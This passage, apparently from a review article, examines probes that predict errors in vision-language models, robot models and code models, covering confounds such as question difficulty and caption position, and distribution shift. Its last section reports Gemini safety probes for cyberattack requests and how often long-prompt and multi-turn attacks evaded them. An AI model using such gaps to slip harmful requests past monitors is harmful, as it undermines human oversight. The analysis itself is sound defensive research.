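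They split the questions at random and didn't test the probes on a benchmark left out of training. Averaged over the models, AUROC was 0.873 on all questions but lower within each of the eight subject areas. It ranged from 0.863 for attributes such as colour to 0.456 for video and the order of events, where the models hallucinated 47% of the time. Part of the overall score therefore seems to come from the probes distinguishing subjects with many errors from subjects with few.

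### Recognising difficult inputs

A probe can score very well by detecting only whether a question is hard. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a failure rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a failure rate of 90%. This probe would have an AUROC of 0.90, but given two answers to the same question, it could do no better than chance at identifying which one is wrong.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of text-only models that write programs, to predict whether a program would pass its tests. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, AUROC was 0.878 on new problems in the programming language used for training and 0.790 in other languages. But when they compared only programs written for the same problem, every method they tried scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in the other languages. They conclude that the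 predictors are more useful for finding problems that need checking than for choosing among several solutions to the same problem.

If a probe predicts when a model will fail, an engineer could use it to send difficult questions to a person or a stronger model. But the probe doesn't show why the model fails, for example whether a VLM's encoder failed to represent an object or its decoder failed to use that information.

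Some predictors rely on even simpler cues. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven scores for detecting hallucinated objects in captions. None is a trained probe, but five use attention or activations. The best of these had an average AUROC of 0.813 across six VLMs. A word's position in the caption, divided by the caption's length, did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.805. VLMs hallucinate more towards the end of a caption, perhaps because they mention the obvious objects first.

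Two attention-based scores relied almost entirely on position in the caption. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, they worked nearly as well when a blank image replaced the photograph. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to describe the least obvious objects first, it hallucinated earlier in the caption, and both scores fell to near chance. The new prompt broke the link between position and error, which is enough to explain the drop even if the model lost no visual information.

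Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (*HaloProbe*, 2026) found that accounting for an object's position in the caption can reverse the apparent link between attention to the image and hallucination. On average, LLaVA-1.5-7B attended more to the image when it named a real object than when it named a hallucinated one. At most individual positions, however, attention was the same or higher for hallucinated objects. The averages differ because attention to the image declines over the caption and hallucinated objects tend to come later.

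Their solution is to train two predictors. The first uses attention and output confidence, and trains on data in which correct and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and level of repetition. It gives a probability $a$ that the object is correct. The second uses only position and repetition, with the natural frequencies, and gives a probability $b$. The combined probability $p$ satisfies

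$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

This separation could also help when the failure rate changes. If the internal signals of correct and hallucinated objects stay the same, an engineer needs to re-estimate only $b$.

Probes that predict whether a question is answerable can rely on similar shortcuts. In *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a probe given only the question text had an AUROC of 1.00 on one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, because the unanswerable questions differed in form from the answerable ones. A probe given only the image also reached 1.00 on part of the TUBench benchmark, because masking had left visible traces. A high score on either part is therefore not evidence that a probe compares the question with the image.

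### Other datasets, altered images and other models

In *VIB-Probe*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained hallucination detectors on one part of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, and tested them on other datasets without refitting. The score of a plain probe on hidden states fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect, a set of longer image descriptions labelled by experts. The score of their own probe fell less. That probe compresses the outputs of all the attention heads to 256 numbers, with a penalty for keeping information that doesn't help predict the label.

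They also rotated and blurred test images and changed their brightness. These are the AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Detector | POPE, ordinary | POPE, altered | COCO captions, ordinary | COCO captions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the output | 0.774 | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.510 |
| Plain probe on hidden states | 0.947 | 0.769 | 0.723 | 0.632 |
| Attention-based detector (DHCP) | 0.949 | 0.848 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
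| Compressed probe | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.752 | 0.738 |

All four methods used signals from the same frozen model. On altered POPE images, the compressed probe still reached 0.888, so the plain probe's 0.769 understates how much information about errors remained in the model. Some of the change may still lie in the model itself. Output uncertainty uses no trained probe that could become outdated, yet its ability to predict errors fell almost to chance, so the altered images had evidently changed how the model's errors related to its uncertainty. Refitting the plain probe would show how much of its lost performance was recoverable.

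How well a detector transfers also depends on which datasets it is trained and tested on. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports that DHCP had an AUROC of 0.778 on LLaVA-1.5-7B when trained on POPE and tested on Pascal VOC, another set of photographs, but 0.659 when trained on Pascal VOC and tested on POPE. The paper's own detector scored 0.867 and 0.748, respectively. One successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another dataset.

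A detector's threshold can transfer to a different VLM less well than its ranking does. In *HALMES* (2026), moving detectors between Qwen and InternVL lowered AUROC from above 0.90 to 0.80 in one direction and 0.86 in the other, and raised the false-alarm rate to about 34% in both. The detection rate was still 93% when the detector was trained on Qwen and tested on InternVL, so a higher threshold might have removed many of the false alarms while somewhat reducing detection.

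### Warnings before a robot fails

For robots, timing also matters, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the failure. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, on five simulated tasks. They ran each task 20 times with ordinary images and 20 times under each of three visual shifts. One covered part of the view with a black rectangle, another moved the image as if the camera had jittered, and the third rescaled the colours. The rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%.

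They trained a probe on the runs with the rectangle to recognise the last 20 time steps before a failure, then evaluated it on the last 15, a mismatch they acknowledge. For comparison, they used the direction between the average activations of failed and successful runs. They also tried a method that needs no activations, which alters the image slightly several times and measures how much the robot's chosen actions vary. The results below are for failed runs, with the activations from layer 16:

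| Monitor | AUROC, rectangle | AUPRC, rectangle | AUROC, jitter | AUPRC, jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.689 | 0.062 |
| Difference between averages | 0.654 | 0.057 | 0.635 | 0.051 |
| Variation in actions | 0.496 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive steps, which was probably about 3% here, since monitors close to chance scored about 0.03. The probe's AUPRC of 0.352 is far higher, but it still means many alarms would be false, despite an AUROC of 0.972.

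The 0.972 comes from test runs with the same tasks, starting states and random seed as the training runs, so it doesn't measure prediction on new episodes. The probe may have recognised familiar situations. It may also have used elapsed time. If the software had logged no specific fault, such as a dropped object, Mahato and Ren set the failure time to the end of the run. In those runs, a probe that detects how long the robot has been working can identify the last 15 steps. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may detect progress through the task. A baseline that uses only the step number would show how much of the score this could explain. Word position serves as a similar baseline for captions.

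The jitter result suggests that the probe responds to more than the black rectangle, although it might respond to poor image quality in general. The probe's drop to 0.689 doesn't show that jitter damaged OpenVLA's representation, because the probe wasn't refitted on jittered runs. The earlier comparison of clean-trained and refitted probes on Pi0 shows why refitting matters.

The colour shift produced no failures in 100 runs, so it couldn't test the probe. Ordinary runs from the same starting states failed 43 times in 100, which is hard to reconcile with this result and raises some doubt about the failure records.

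Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on ordinary runs. The layer-16 probe then gave an average of 3.32 warnings per ordinary run. They rightly conclude that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee few warnings on ordinary runs, but the number of warnings depends heavily on the threshold rule. Each warning lasted three steps, and warnings were active 2.63% of the time, which implies runs of about 380 steps. About 19 of those steps will exceed a 95th-percentile threshold however good the probe is. Some of the warnings may also have been justified, because OpenVLA often failed on ordinary images.

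Conformal prediction can instead set a threshold that limits false alarms per run. A simple version takes the highest score from each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 95th of these in ascending order. A new successful run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of raising any alarm. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on the internal features of robot models and tests it on unseen tasks. It uses conformal prediction with a threshold that varies over the course of a run. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends this work to shifts between training and use. The basic guarantee covers only runs like those used to set the threshold, so fog or a moved camera can invalidate it.

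### Longer prompts and probes in production

The best evidence that a probe can fail without the representation having degraded comes from a text-only study. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify prompts as harmful or not. They don't predict the model's own mistakes, but they have the same problems with thresholds and distribution shift as probes that do.

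Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens and on conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. The first three columns below show the share of attacks each classifier missed.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Attacks over several turns | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
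|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

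The linear probe averages over all tokens, so a short malicious request in a huge prompt hardly affects its score. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it too missed most long attacks until its training included long prompts. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so its activations must already have contained the information needed to detect those attacks. Training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute. Using only the highest token scores catches every long attack without training on long prompts, but a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score highly by chance. The method that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

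The probes still had difficulty detecting attacks in multi-turn conversations, even though the training data included some such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more of these attacks than short ones when prompted to classify them, so the probes' design is probably not the only cause.

Because attacks are rare in normal use, false alarms are an especially serious problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose thresholds using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. They also tested a system in which a language model checks a prompt only when the probe's score is uncertain. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty in these error estimates was large.

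They report that this work informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, which include some real user prompts with personal information removed, and don't show how often alarms in production are correct. The evidence on images is further from ordinary use, because Mahato and Ren's robot worked only in a simulator and the hallucination results come from benchmark questions and captions of dataset photographs.
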